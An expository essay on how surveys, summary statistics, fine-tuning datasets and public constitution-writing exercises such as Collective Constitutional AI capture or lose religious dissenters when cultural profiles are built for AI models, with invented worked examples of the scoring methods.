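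To check whether the men were saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 more married men of the same ages across the country. When asked directly, 82% agreed, and the list experiment gave 80%. In the Arab Barometer's survey of 2010 and 2011, 77% of Saudi men had agreed. So the men seem to have answered an anonymous questionnaire truthfully even though they misjudged one another. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged other men's views by far the most.

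Correcting the mistake changed what some of the men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men in Riyadh how the men in their session had really answered. They then offered every man a choice between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of the others. Three to five months later, 16.2% of the informed men said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the rest. Slightly more of the informed men's wives were also working outside the home, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

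So surveys can sometimes capture dissenters' views. A profile built from sermons, newspapers or official statements would probably have recorded the norm these men thought their neighbours held, while a private questionnaire showed that most of them rejected it. The 87% shouldn't be read as strong support, though, because agreeing that women should be "allowed" to work commits a husband to very little, and only 4% of the men in the national sample had a wife who worked outside the home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimation among both male and female students, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how women's work affects the family.

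Researchers have found similar mistakes elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues mention a study in which most male Kuwaiti students thought that women should work outside the home but believed that most of their religious community would disapprove. They also cite evidence that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Bursztyn, Yanagizawa-Drott and three other economists later compared 60 countries in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023) and found that people generally underestimated support for women's right to work outside the home.

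A second question in the same comparison was whether employers should give women priority for leadership positions. People underestimated support for this too in countries with less gender equality, but overestimated it in more equal countries. Publishing the true figures there would presumably discourage reformers who want such a policy. It's also unclear how widely the behavioural results apply, and the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* calls for more research into whether people elsewhere would act on such information as the Saudi men did.

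### Two pictures of religion in Iran

In Saudi Arabia, direct anonymous questions seem to have been enough. Pollsters who study Iran disagree about whether ordinary interviews can work there. GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, argues that Iranians who fear the state will censor or change their answers in telephone or door-to-door interviews, so it uses anonymous online surveys. Its 2020 survey, by Maleki and Tamimi Arab, spread through Telegram, Instagram, WhatsApp and other networks and drew more than 50,000 people. The researchers removed contradictory answers, people under 20 and those living abroad, which left 39,981 respondents.

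They then weighted the sample to match literate Iranian adults. In the weighted sample, 32% identified as Shi'ite Muslims, 5% as Sunni Muslims, 9% as atheists and 22% as "none", and 47% said they had gone from being religious to non-religious. The Conversation's *Iran's secular shift* notes that Iran's census records 99.5% of the population as Muslim.

Comparisons with conventional surveys support the same conclusion. *How do leading methods mislead?* (2021) compares a later GAMAAN survey with the World Values Survey's face-to-face interviews in Iran in 2020 and concludes that the anonymous answers were more realistic. *How to measure non-public opinions* compares GAMAAN's results with those of the World Values Survey, Gallup and IranPoll. They differed by about 50 percentage points on various sensitive questions but agreed closely on many non-sensitive ones. The conventional results also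 resembled the answers of GAMAAN respondents who support the regime.

This is good evidence of concealment, because a sample of unusual people should have given inaccurate results on the harmless questions too. It isn't conclusive, because Iranians who take an anonymous survey about religion may well have ordinary jobs and household incomes and still be much less religious than those who don't take one.

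The raw sample was certainly unusual. About 85% of the respondents had a higher education, compared with 28% of literate adults, and 41% lived in Tehran province, compared with 19%. Only 3.5% lived in rural areas. To correct for education alone, the researchers had to count each person without a higher education about fifteen times as heavily as each person with one. After all the weighting, the 39,981 respondents were worth about as much as a simple random sample of 1,911, a design effect of nearly 21. (The figure for Pew's Italian survey was 2.18.)

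Maleki and Tamimi Arab acknowledge that such a survey is more likely to reach people who share the organisers' views or have a special interest in the topic. They tried to counter this by also spreading the survey through pro-regime Shi'ite networks and by weighting on how people had voted in 2017. IranPoll is more pessimistic about online surveys, including its own, and concedes that weighting can never fully remove the bias towards people who are keen to take part.

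In the survey's strangest result, about 8% of respondents identified with Zoroastrianism, the religion of ancient Iran. That would amount to more than 3.5 million of the country's 47 million literate adults. Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki (2023) concede in *Survey Zoroastrians* that this is many times the number otherwise on record. Many of these respondents were probably expressing an aspiration or distancing themselves from Islam. Their answers are still informative about dissent in Iran, but a profile builder who took them literally would wrongly report a religious community of millions.

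Defenders of telephone polling also have evidence. University of Maryland's *Methodological Note* (2026) reports a generally close match between its Iranian samples and the 2016 census. In March 2023, the university's pollsters tested the common belief that mobile users are more critical of the government by drawing a quarter of a sample from mobile numbers. They found no evidence that calling only landlines had biased the results. Both checks concern who answers the phone, but a frightened woman can give her age and province accurately and still lie about whether she prays.

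GAMAAN now finds respondents by working with providers of VPNs, tools that let people get around internet censorship, and inviting a random selection of their users. By its own figures, about 80% of Iranians use the internet and about 90% of those use such tools, so this method could reach roughly 72% of the population. *VPN sampling* argues that weighting can substantially reduce the errors of a large and diverse online sample, but that nothing can effectively remove the errors that fear causes in an interview. The claim about weighting holds only if the Iranians who take part think like nonparticipants of the same age, education and voting record.

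If online surveys attract too many secular Iranians, and secular Iranians are afraid to reveal their views in interviews, the true figures lie between the two sets of results. The difference affects whom a profile covers. A profile of Iran's Muslims would describe nearly everyone in the country according to the census, but about 37% of literate adults according to GAMAAN. If GAMAAN's figures are right, many of the people the census counts as Muslims would regard themselves as having left Islam.

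## Reducing survey answers to a profile

After the interviews, a researcher has a file with one row of answers per person. To make a profile, she has to reduce those rows to something that fits in a prompt, a training set or an answer key. The views of dissenters who took part and answered honestly can still be lost at this stage.

Many questions in the World Values Survey have a ten-point scale. Suppose everyone in the example community answers truthfully on such a scale, where 1 means "women may never lead public worship" and 10 means "women may always lead it". The 70% who say no choose 1, the 15% who are unsure choose 5, and the 15% who say yes choose 10. In a second invented community, 5% choose 2 and 95% choose 3.

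| | Example community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 70% at 1, 15% at 5, 15% at 10 | 5% at 2, 95% at 3 |
| Mean | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Mode | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.28 | 0.22 |

The means are identical, so a profile that stored only means would describe a community with 150,000 dissenters and one with almost no disagreement identically. The mode distinguishes the two, but it would make the example community look as if all million members chose 1. The standard deviation shows that people disagree, but not that a small group sits at the far end of the scale. The builder has to keep the distribution to show that group.

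### Countries as points on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the best-known profile built from averages, a map of countries based on ten survey questions. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, plus two composite measures. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

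Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map to place OpenAI's models on it. They started with 393,536 people's answers from surveys between 2005 and 2022. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the combinations of questions along which people varied most, and kept the top two as the map's axes. These axes accounted for 39% of the variation in the answers, so most of the variation was lost before any averaging. The researchers then gave each person a score on each axis, averaged the scores for each country and survey year, and averaged the years. In a country where reformers gained ground between 2005 and 2022, averaging the years would blend the newer views with the older ones.

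Averaging across people can also make different countries look alike. Suppose half of one country's people are traditional and stress survival, while the other half are secular and stress self-expression. In a second country, half are traditional but stress self-expression, as a devout reformer who accepts homosexuality might, and half are secular but stress survival. If the two halves of each country are equally far from the centre in opposite directions, both countries average out to the centre. Readers can't tell from the map that only the second country has such reformers.

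Five countries are missing from the map because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. One of them is Egypt, where the survey team left out the question about homosexuality in 2018.

To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues set its randomness to zero and told it to answer as an "average human being", giving only a number without reasons. When they repeated this with a country named in the instructions, GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' real positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Even a distance of zero would have shown only that the model knew the average Jordanian's position, because the comparison doesn't measure disagreement among Jordanians.

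It isn't clear that a model even has a stable position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to twelve models under 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated

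noise-to-signal ratio = (variation from chance + variation from wording) / spread between models

In 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, more than the average distance that remained between GPT-4o and the countries in the earlier study.

The 42% needs to be read with care because a high ratio can mean either that a model's answers are erratic or that the models resemble one another, since the "signal" is the difference between them. Most of the twelve models were also small, and newer ones may be more consistent. A low ratio, as Nguyen and Ahmad stress, would prove only that a model answers consistently, and consistent answers needn't reflect any human culture.

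The least stable answers and the refusals often concerned subjects on which people dissent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 refused every version of the questions about homosexuality and abortion, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map, just as Tao and colleagues couldn't place Egypt.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Two datasets from 2023 established the practice of comparing models with full distributions of survey answers, and researchers still use both. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built one of them, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions in 15 polls of Pew's standing US panel (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023). They calculated the share of all respondents, and of each of 60 demographic groups, who chose each answer. They then asked nine models the same questions and recorded the probability each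 model assigned to each answer.

To compare the two distributions, they used the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each distribution as piles of earth along the answer scale, this is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For a question with *N* possible answers, numbered from 1 to *N*, the similarity between a model and a group is

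similarity = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance and *N* − 1 is the scale's range. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The final score is the average over all the questions.

Suppose a model reproduces the example community's answers perfectly, except that it moves everyone who says yes, reformers and critics alike, from 10 to 5, turning every dissenter into someone who is unsure. The work is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and the range is 9, so the similarity is 1 − 0.75/9, or 0.92. If the model moved only the reformers, it would score 0.94. A builder would probably consider 0.92 a very good score, since the nine models scored from about 0.66 to 0.83 against Americans grouped by ideology or income. The comparison is loose because those scores are averages over many questions.

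The second dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, extended the approach to other countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, and recorded the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the shares answer by answer and ignores the order of the answers. The choice of measure matters a great deal to dissenters, as four invented errors show (the Jensen-Shannon figures use logarithms to base 2):

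| What a model does to the example community's answers | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every yes from 10 to 9 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Moves every yes from 10 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Moves every yes from 10 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Puts the whole community at 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Jensen-Shannon measure gives a better score to a model that turns every dissenter into an outright opponent than to one that only softens their answers from 10 to 9. The Wasserstein measure ranks the first three errors sensibly but penalizes all of them lightly, because a small group can't change the score much. Neither measure is a good way to detect a missing minority. It would be safer to report, alongside the score, any answer that a substantial share of people gave but the model almost never gives.

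Durmus and colleagues used a GlobalOpinionQA question to ask a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", whereas about 31% of Russians surveyed had said unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable. The model thus gave almost no probability to the more common of the two views, and its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Yet across all the questions, naming Russia in the prompt made the model's answers more similar to Russians'.

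Santurkar and colleagues found a related problem in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically gave more than 99% probability to a single answer. On contentious topics, its answers came closest to the most common views of liberals and moderates, but without the disagreement among them. If the researchers had compared only the most common answers, the model would have looked highly representative of Democrats. They also listed Mormons among the groups that all nine models represented poorly. But a model could score better for Mormons as a group without better representing the Mormons who favour ordaining women.

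These models are long obsolete, but researchers still apply the method to newer ones. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) used 2,088 of GlobalOpinionQA's questions. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew's surveys of religion in 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. These minorities were religious groups, so we can learn little from this finding about people who dissent within a religion.

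Durmus and colleagues conceded that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree. Most later work has used distributions to grade models rather than to train them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to make a model's answers match a distribution of human values.

### Would finer subgroups help?

A common reply is that a country is too coarse a unit. Dividing it by age, sex, ethnicity and religion might reveal differences between subgroups that a national figure hides. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* is a good test of this idea because it pursued it thoroughly in a diverse society.

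The study used answers from the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore. The researchers deleted "don't know" and missing answers and kept 214 questions. They grouped people by sex, age group, ethnicity and religion, first by one trait at a time and then by two. They kept the 98 subgroups with at least 30 members and treated each subgroup's most common answer to a question as the correct one.

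They then fine-tuned seven small open models on 50 of the subgroups. Each training example assigned the model an identity, such as a typical Singaporean who is female and Buddhist, and paired a survey question with the most common answer. They tested the models on the other 48 subgroups, which combined traits in ways the models hadn't seen in training, such as age with religion.

| Average of seven models on the 48 unseen subgroups | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
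|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of modal answers predicted correctly) | 45.0% | 62.4% |
| Average error, as a share of the answer scale | 26.9% | 17.3% |
| Gap in accuracy between best- and worst-served subgroups | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Gap in error between best- and worst-served subgroups | 28.0% | 33.6% |

(Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest figures divided by the highest.)

This is an impressive demonstration that models can learn what is typical of a subgroup. Sailor2, one of the small models, rose from 35.6% to 72.0% with fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without it. The effect on fairness was mixed. The gap in accuracy narrowed, but the gap in error widened in relative terms, because every group improved but the best-served groups' errors shrank by a larger proportion. Among subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, the average error for the worst-served group,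 Malays aged 55 to 64, fell from 31.3% of the scale to 21.5%, and the distance between the worst- and best-served groups fell from about 8 percentage points to 7.

None of these figures describes dissenters, because the researchers kept only the most common answer from each subgroup in the answer key. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that this "may silence minority viewpoints within subgroups".

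Dividing people into finer subgroups adds dissenters' answer to the profile only if they are the largest bloc in some subgroup. In the earlier version of the example community, 25% of people under 40 and 5% of older people would say yes. If 15% of each half are unsure, 60% of the younger half and 80% of the older half would say no, so "no" is the most common answer in both. Similarly, if a profile of the Mormons Pew surveyed had a separate entry for each sex, both entries would be "no", since large majorities of men and women opposed women's ordination.

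The scoring further favors the majority. A model that matched the example community's distribution by answering "no" in 70% of its replies would score 70% for accuracy, while a model that always answered "no" would score 100%.

Finer subgroups help when a disagreement follows demographic lines. In Singapore, the most common answer about attending religious services was "once a week" among women aged 55 to 64 but "never" among men aged 25 to 34, a difference that a single national mode cannot show. But demographic traits usually explain little of what people think. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which these traits accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

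Sample size also limits how finely a builder can divide respondents. In Singapore, the 30-person minimum excluded 13.7% of respondents from the subgroups defined by age and religion. It also excluded 8 Chinese Muslims and 10 Indians with no religion from the subgroups defined by ethnicity and religion, and these are the kind of people broader categories describe badly. Even a subgroup of 30 from the example community would include only about three reformers.

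Keeping each subgroup's full distribution of answers would solve part of the problem, and the Singapore researchers recommend it as a next step. It would also change which topics look contentious. The researchers ranked twelve topics by how often subgroups differed in their most common answer, and again by the Wasserstein distance between the subgroups' distributions. Religion came first in both rankings, but they were otherwise almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. A builder who used only the most common answers to decide which topics need careful treatment could overlook several of the most divisive ones.

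Deleting "don't know" answers also distorts the profile. If the example community's unsure members all gave that answer, deleting it would raise the recorded share of "no" from 70% to 82.4% and of "yes" from 15% to 17.6%. If a third of the dissenting "yes" group also said "don't know" out of caution, the recorded share of "yes" would instead be 12.5%.

### Does the community share one view?

The methods so far summarise a community's answers without checking whether its members share a view. Cultural consensus theory, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and two colleagues introduced in 1986, starts with that check. An anthropologist who asks villagers which plants cure a fever has no answer key. But if the villagers share a body of knowledge, those who know it best should agree with one another most, and she can infer the shared answers from the pattern of agreement.

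Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to the World Values Survey in ten countries. For a group of related questions, they calculated how strongly each person's answers correlated with everyone else's, then looked for a single underlying factor that would account for these correlations. If one factor explains most of the pattern, people probably share a view, while a weak first factor suggests several views or none. Each person receives a "competence" score for how closely their answers follow the shared pattern. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to people with higher scores.

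"Competence" is a poor word for moral questions, because the score rewards agreement with the majority. A reformer who shares most of her tradition's beliefs will score well on the other questions and keep much of her influence, while someone who rejects the tradition will not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the example community's members who say no have an average competence of 0.9, the unsure 0.6, the reformers 0.8 and the critics 0.2. The consensus answer on the ten-point scale is then (0.63 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.81, or 2.44, which is still a single number that nobody chose. But the method has discounted the critics far more than the reformers, which no other method here can do.

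The formula that Pothugunta and Lalor used does not distinguish between positive and negative scores on the shared factor, so someone who consistently answers the opposite of the majority can also count as competent.

The study compared the survey respondents with ten models, each of which answered under six prompts. On religious values, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones on every question in five ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in five that were more homogeneous. But the first factor explained about 17 percentage points more of the variance among the models than among people. So the models mostly identified the prevailing religious view but exaggerated how much people agreed on it. On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with one another less than people did, especially about the homogeneous countries. On science and technology, they agreed with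 one another more than people did, but often on answers that differed from the human consensus.

Some of the exaggerated agreement probably comes from the design. Human respondents answered only for themselves, but most of the prompts asked models how "someone from" a country would answer. A model that could describe a country's dissenters in detail might therefore still have given the typical view. Several of the models were also closely related.

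The method is a promising way to check whether a profile needs more than one entry, but it is likely to miss reformers in particular. People who agree with their community on eleven religious questions and disagree on the twelfth will barely weaken the first factor, so the analysis will still indicate a shared view. The researchers also removed everyone with a missing answer, which would exclude a dissenter who skipped a single risky question. They called their homogeneous countries "single-culture" based on an index of ethnic diversity, which does not measure whether Greeks or Japanese agree with one another.

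### Keeping every person's answers

A builder can avoid summarising by keeping a separate record for each respondent. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this in *PLURAL* for 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries. They turned these people's answers from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study into about 500,000 training examples.

A language model received one person's demographic details and answers to a group of related questions. It wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. A second step expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. The result is a preference dataset, a collection of choices between model answers, although no respondent saw the replies or chose between them.

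The conversion preserved disagreement well. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far apart people in the same country were before and after the conversion, and the two sets of distances differed by only about 5% of the average. A respondent who dissented in the survey should therefore still dissent in the data. With 100 people per country, the dataset could include about 15 dissenters from a country divided like the example community, but an opinion held by 2% of a population would have about a 13% chance of being missing.

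The dissenters fared worse when the researchers put the data to use. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of five countries and judged it by its distance from the country's average on nine cultural dimensions, which fell by between 15.7% and 27.7%. They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more "typical of values commonly held" in their country. Evaluators in India and Japan clearly preferred the fine-tuned model to the original, but a model that had learned to speak for a reformer would have lost that contest. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a national average is only one possible target and say that their individual records allow others to try different ones. (The fine-tuned models also resembled one another far more than the real countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles.)

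The dataset has another weakness for anyone interested in reformers. A person's survey answers rarely include her reasons, so the language model had to make up the arguments in the replies. If a woman supported women leading worship because of her scriptures, the dataset might attribute her support to a belief in equal rights at work. The researchers also left out questions about personal practice, such as how often people attend religious services, because the answers don't show what an AI should recommend. That is a fair reason, but such questions would help distinguish a devout reformer from someone who has drifted away from the religion.

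### What a distribution still lacks

Of the summaries compared here, a full distribution is the best for dissenters because it shows how many there are. A builder can also calculate the mean or mode from it later, but can't recover the distribution from either of those. It takes little storage, at ten numbers per question instead of one.

But the usual distribution covers one question at a time. It might show that 80% of a country's people call God very important and 30% disagree that men make better political leaders than women. Between 10% and 30% must then hold both views, but the exact figure has to be calculated from each respondent's answers. Publishing combined results for pairs of questions would help, though it would reduce privacy somewhat in a small community.

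Even each respondent's individual answers don't include reasons if nobody asked for them. No statistical method can tell a reformer from a critic if both answered every question identically, so the survey has to include a follow-up question about reasons.

A distribution also shows little about intensity, or how much the issue matters to people. A person can choose 10, meaning she agrees completely, on an issue she hardly ever thinks about. Suppose most of the 700,000 who say no would readily accept a change, while most of the 100,000 reformers consider the present rule a grave injustice. The distribution would be the same if most of the opponents felt strongly and most of the reformers did not. A second question about how important the issue is would distinguish these situations, although people who expected their answers to influence an AI system would have a reason to exaggerate.

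## Writing a constitution from public votes

When the public helps write a constitution for a model, participants can propose their own statements and vote on one another's, whereas survey respondents can only answer the questions researchers ask. This should suit reformers, who can include their reasons in what they propose, as in "Our scriptures allow women to lead worship". Whether such a statement reaches the model depends on how the organisers cut hundreds of statements down to a list they can train on.

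### From 1,002 Americans to 75 principles

The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a constitution that its staff had compiled, partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they wrote a second constitution from public votes and trained an experimental model on it.

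Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company couldn't track. They admitted only people familiar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced more spam. According to the main text, people qualified if they had read news about it or discussed it with friends and family, but according to the appendix they had to have done both. The researchers assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and in a religious community the people excluded might well be among the most traditional.

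Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, and some were deliberately contentious. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

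Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or unintelligible statements, and requests that a list of principles could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Some moderation is unavoidable, but removing duplicates is risky for reformers. A moderator could easily treat "Our scriptures allow women to lead worship" as a duplicate of "Women should be allowed to lead worship" and remove the reformers' scriptural argument before most people could vote on it.

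Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. The groups total 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated sample. The paper's average of 34 votes per person also fits 1,094 better, so the analysis may have included people outside the final sample.

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with the statement. To decide how many to keep, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and worked down the public's ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. They matched the length to reduce the risk that training would fail, so the cut-off doesn't reflect a judgment about how much agreement a principle should have. They then merged similar statements and reworded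 each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", which produced 75 principles.

Some statements failed because few people agreed with them, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Others failed because the two opinion groups disagreed. The paper gives two opposing examples, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements. Neither made the list, so the constitution does not put either the individual or the collective first. None of the 75 principles mention marginalised communities, non-Western perspectives or democracy, although there were seed statements on all three.

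Many of the principles that passed are hard to disagree with, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Two others could be of some use to dissenters. One favours information that reflects all sides of a situation, and the other favours acknowledging that a question may have more than one correct answer.

Huang and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two scored almost identically on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, especially on disability, which the public's principles explicitly mention. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful but seem to have considered Anthropic's slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons.

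The public's model matched the public's opinions less closely than the other model did. On OpinionQA, the test built from Pew's polls, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to stay neutral on questions they have strong views about, so a public's constitution and its survey answers can call for different behavior from a model. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its principles.

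### How the score treats a minority

For a statement *s*, group-aware consensus is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

with one factor for each opinion group. Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. (It has to be an estimate because most participants vote on only some of the statements.) Multiplying penalises division. If 65% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.42, but if 90% of one and 40% of the other agree, it is 0.36, although the average is the same.

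Suppose the example community holds such an exercise and someone proposes "The AI should say that only men may lead public worship". Among the 15% who think women may lead, 5% support the statement, and everyone else supports it. If that 15% is spread evenly over two opinion groups, agreement in each group is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 86%. If the software puts them in a third group, agreement is 100% in the other two groups and 5% in the third. The table shows the scores for this statement and two other invented ones.

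| Statement | Dissenters spread over two groups | Dissenters as a third group |
|---|---|---|
| "Only men may lead" (supported as above) | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, passes | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, fails |
| "Women may lead" (supported by all dissenters and nobody else) | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.02, fails | 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, fails |
| "The AI should say that members disagree about this" (supported by 90% of every group) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, passes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, passes |

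A minority that forms its own group can therefore block a statement, but it can't get its own statement adopted, no matter how the software sorts people. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to pass, and a view with that much support is no longer a minority view. The minority's best hope is a statement like the third, under which the model would report the disagreement without settling it, but the majority would have to be willing to admit that the disagreement exists.

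The first result is also close to the cut-off. If no dissenter supported the customary rule, the score would be 0.7225 and the statement would narrowly fail. If the 15% who are unsure voted "pass" instead of agreeing, the score would drop to 0.50.

Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements, which probably works against reformers in particular. The example community's critics reject the tradition's authority, so they are likely to disagree with their neighbours about many things and end up in a group of their own. The reformers share most of the tradition's beliefs and may vote with the majority on everything else. If only the critics formed a third group and the reformers stayed spread over the other two, the customary rule would score 0.04. The 50,000 critics would then have blocked the rule, though twice as many reformers could not have done so on their own.

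### Is this majority rule?

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with proving that the public can take part in writing an AI constitution. The usual objection is that this amounts to majority rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model in all cases, even when its user had disagreed with them. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since strong opposition from one small group is enough to keep a statement out.

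The reply is correct for groups that the software finds, but the example community's customary rule passed easily enough when the dissenters were spread out. Even for groups that it finds, the score only blocks statements and doesn't add any. Leaving a topic out of a constitution isn't neutral, because a model with no principle about women leading worship will fall back on whatever it learned elsewhere, which may well be the prevailing view. *Community by Design* (2025) says that the score serves a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc". For example, the score depends on the number of groups. With three groups instead of two, a statement needs about 90% agreement in each to reach 0.723.

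Some exercises look for agreement across demographic groups instead. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, did this with the US public to write guidelines on how AI should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines took two weeks, about $10,000 and more than 1,500 participants. They ranked statements by the level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed least, used GPT-4 to turn the top statements into draft rules, and revised the drafts with experts and the public. Overall support for the final guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and at least 70% in every age, gender, religious, racial, education and party group they checked.

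This is an impressive level of support, but as with survey subgroups, agreement across demographic groups can hide dissenters who are spread evenly among them. Konya and colleagues also collected the most widely shared reasons for and against supporting the guidelines, which could help readers see why some people objected.

### Looking for disagreement

How much people agree also depends on how specific the statements are. The Recursive Public was one of ten projects OpenAI funded in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The think tank Chatham House ran it with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group, and the AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes several of the project's discussions on Polis. When an international group set priorities for governing AI, at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. When a youth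 group considered whether AI should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local culture, only 2 of 51 statements reached 70%. In a separate discussion of principles for the same subject in Taiwan, 43 of 75 statements reached that level.

Participants in the youth group agreed, by 144 votes to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions. They also rejected, by 207 votes to 55, giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. In a community like the one in the example, a model cannot easily satisfy both majorities.

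Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed members of several of the ten teams. They report that the Recursive Public started from the premise that too much emphasis on consensus might be dangerous because it could hide the variety of opinions. A list of agreed principles doesn't show a developer where its decisions will be controversial. Members of vTaiwan therefore treat statements from Polis as a starting point for face-to-face negotiation, and Carl Miller, who worked on the project, wanted discussion to move back and forth between the general and the particular.

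The team's own report is less critical of consensus. It presents points of agreement as priorities for decision-makers and leaves divisive subjects for a second round. Because Polis groups people, the team also used a language model to group similar ideas. They expected this to reduce the risk of obscuring minority opinions. But the resulting map included only statements with more than five votes where more than 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the number of statements from 389 to 250. If the example community had voted 70% against women leading worship, the statement would not have appeared on the map.

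### Giving a minority its share

The methods so far score each statement separately. Organisers could instead judge whether each group has a fair share of the whole list, much as parties win seats under proportional representation. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) describes the ideal, in which decisions reflect a like-minded group's opinions in proportion to its share of the voters. Dissenters make up 15% of the example community, so they would have a claim to about 11 of the 75 principles.

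Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has several versions of this claim. The basic one, justified representation, applies when *n* people choose *k* statements. In any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of a statement on the final list. With a million people and 75 principles, a group needs at least 13,334 members to qualify. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) acknowledges that this is a minimal requirement, because one satisfied member is enough.

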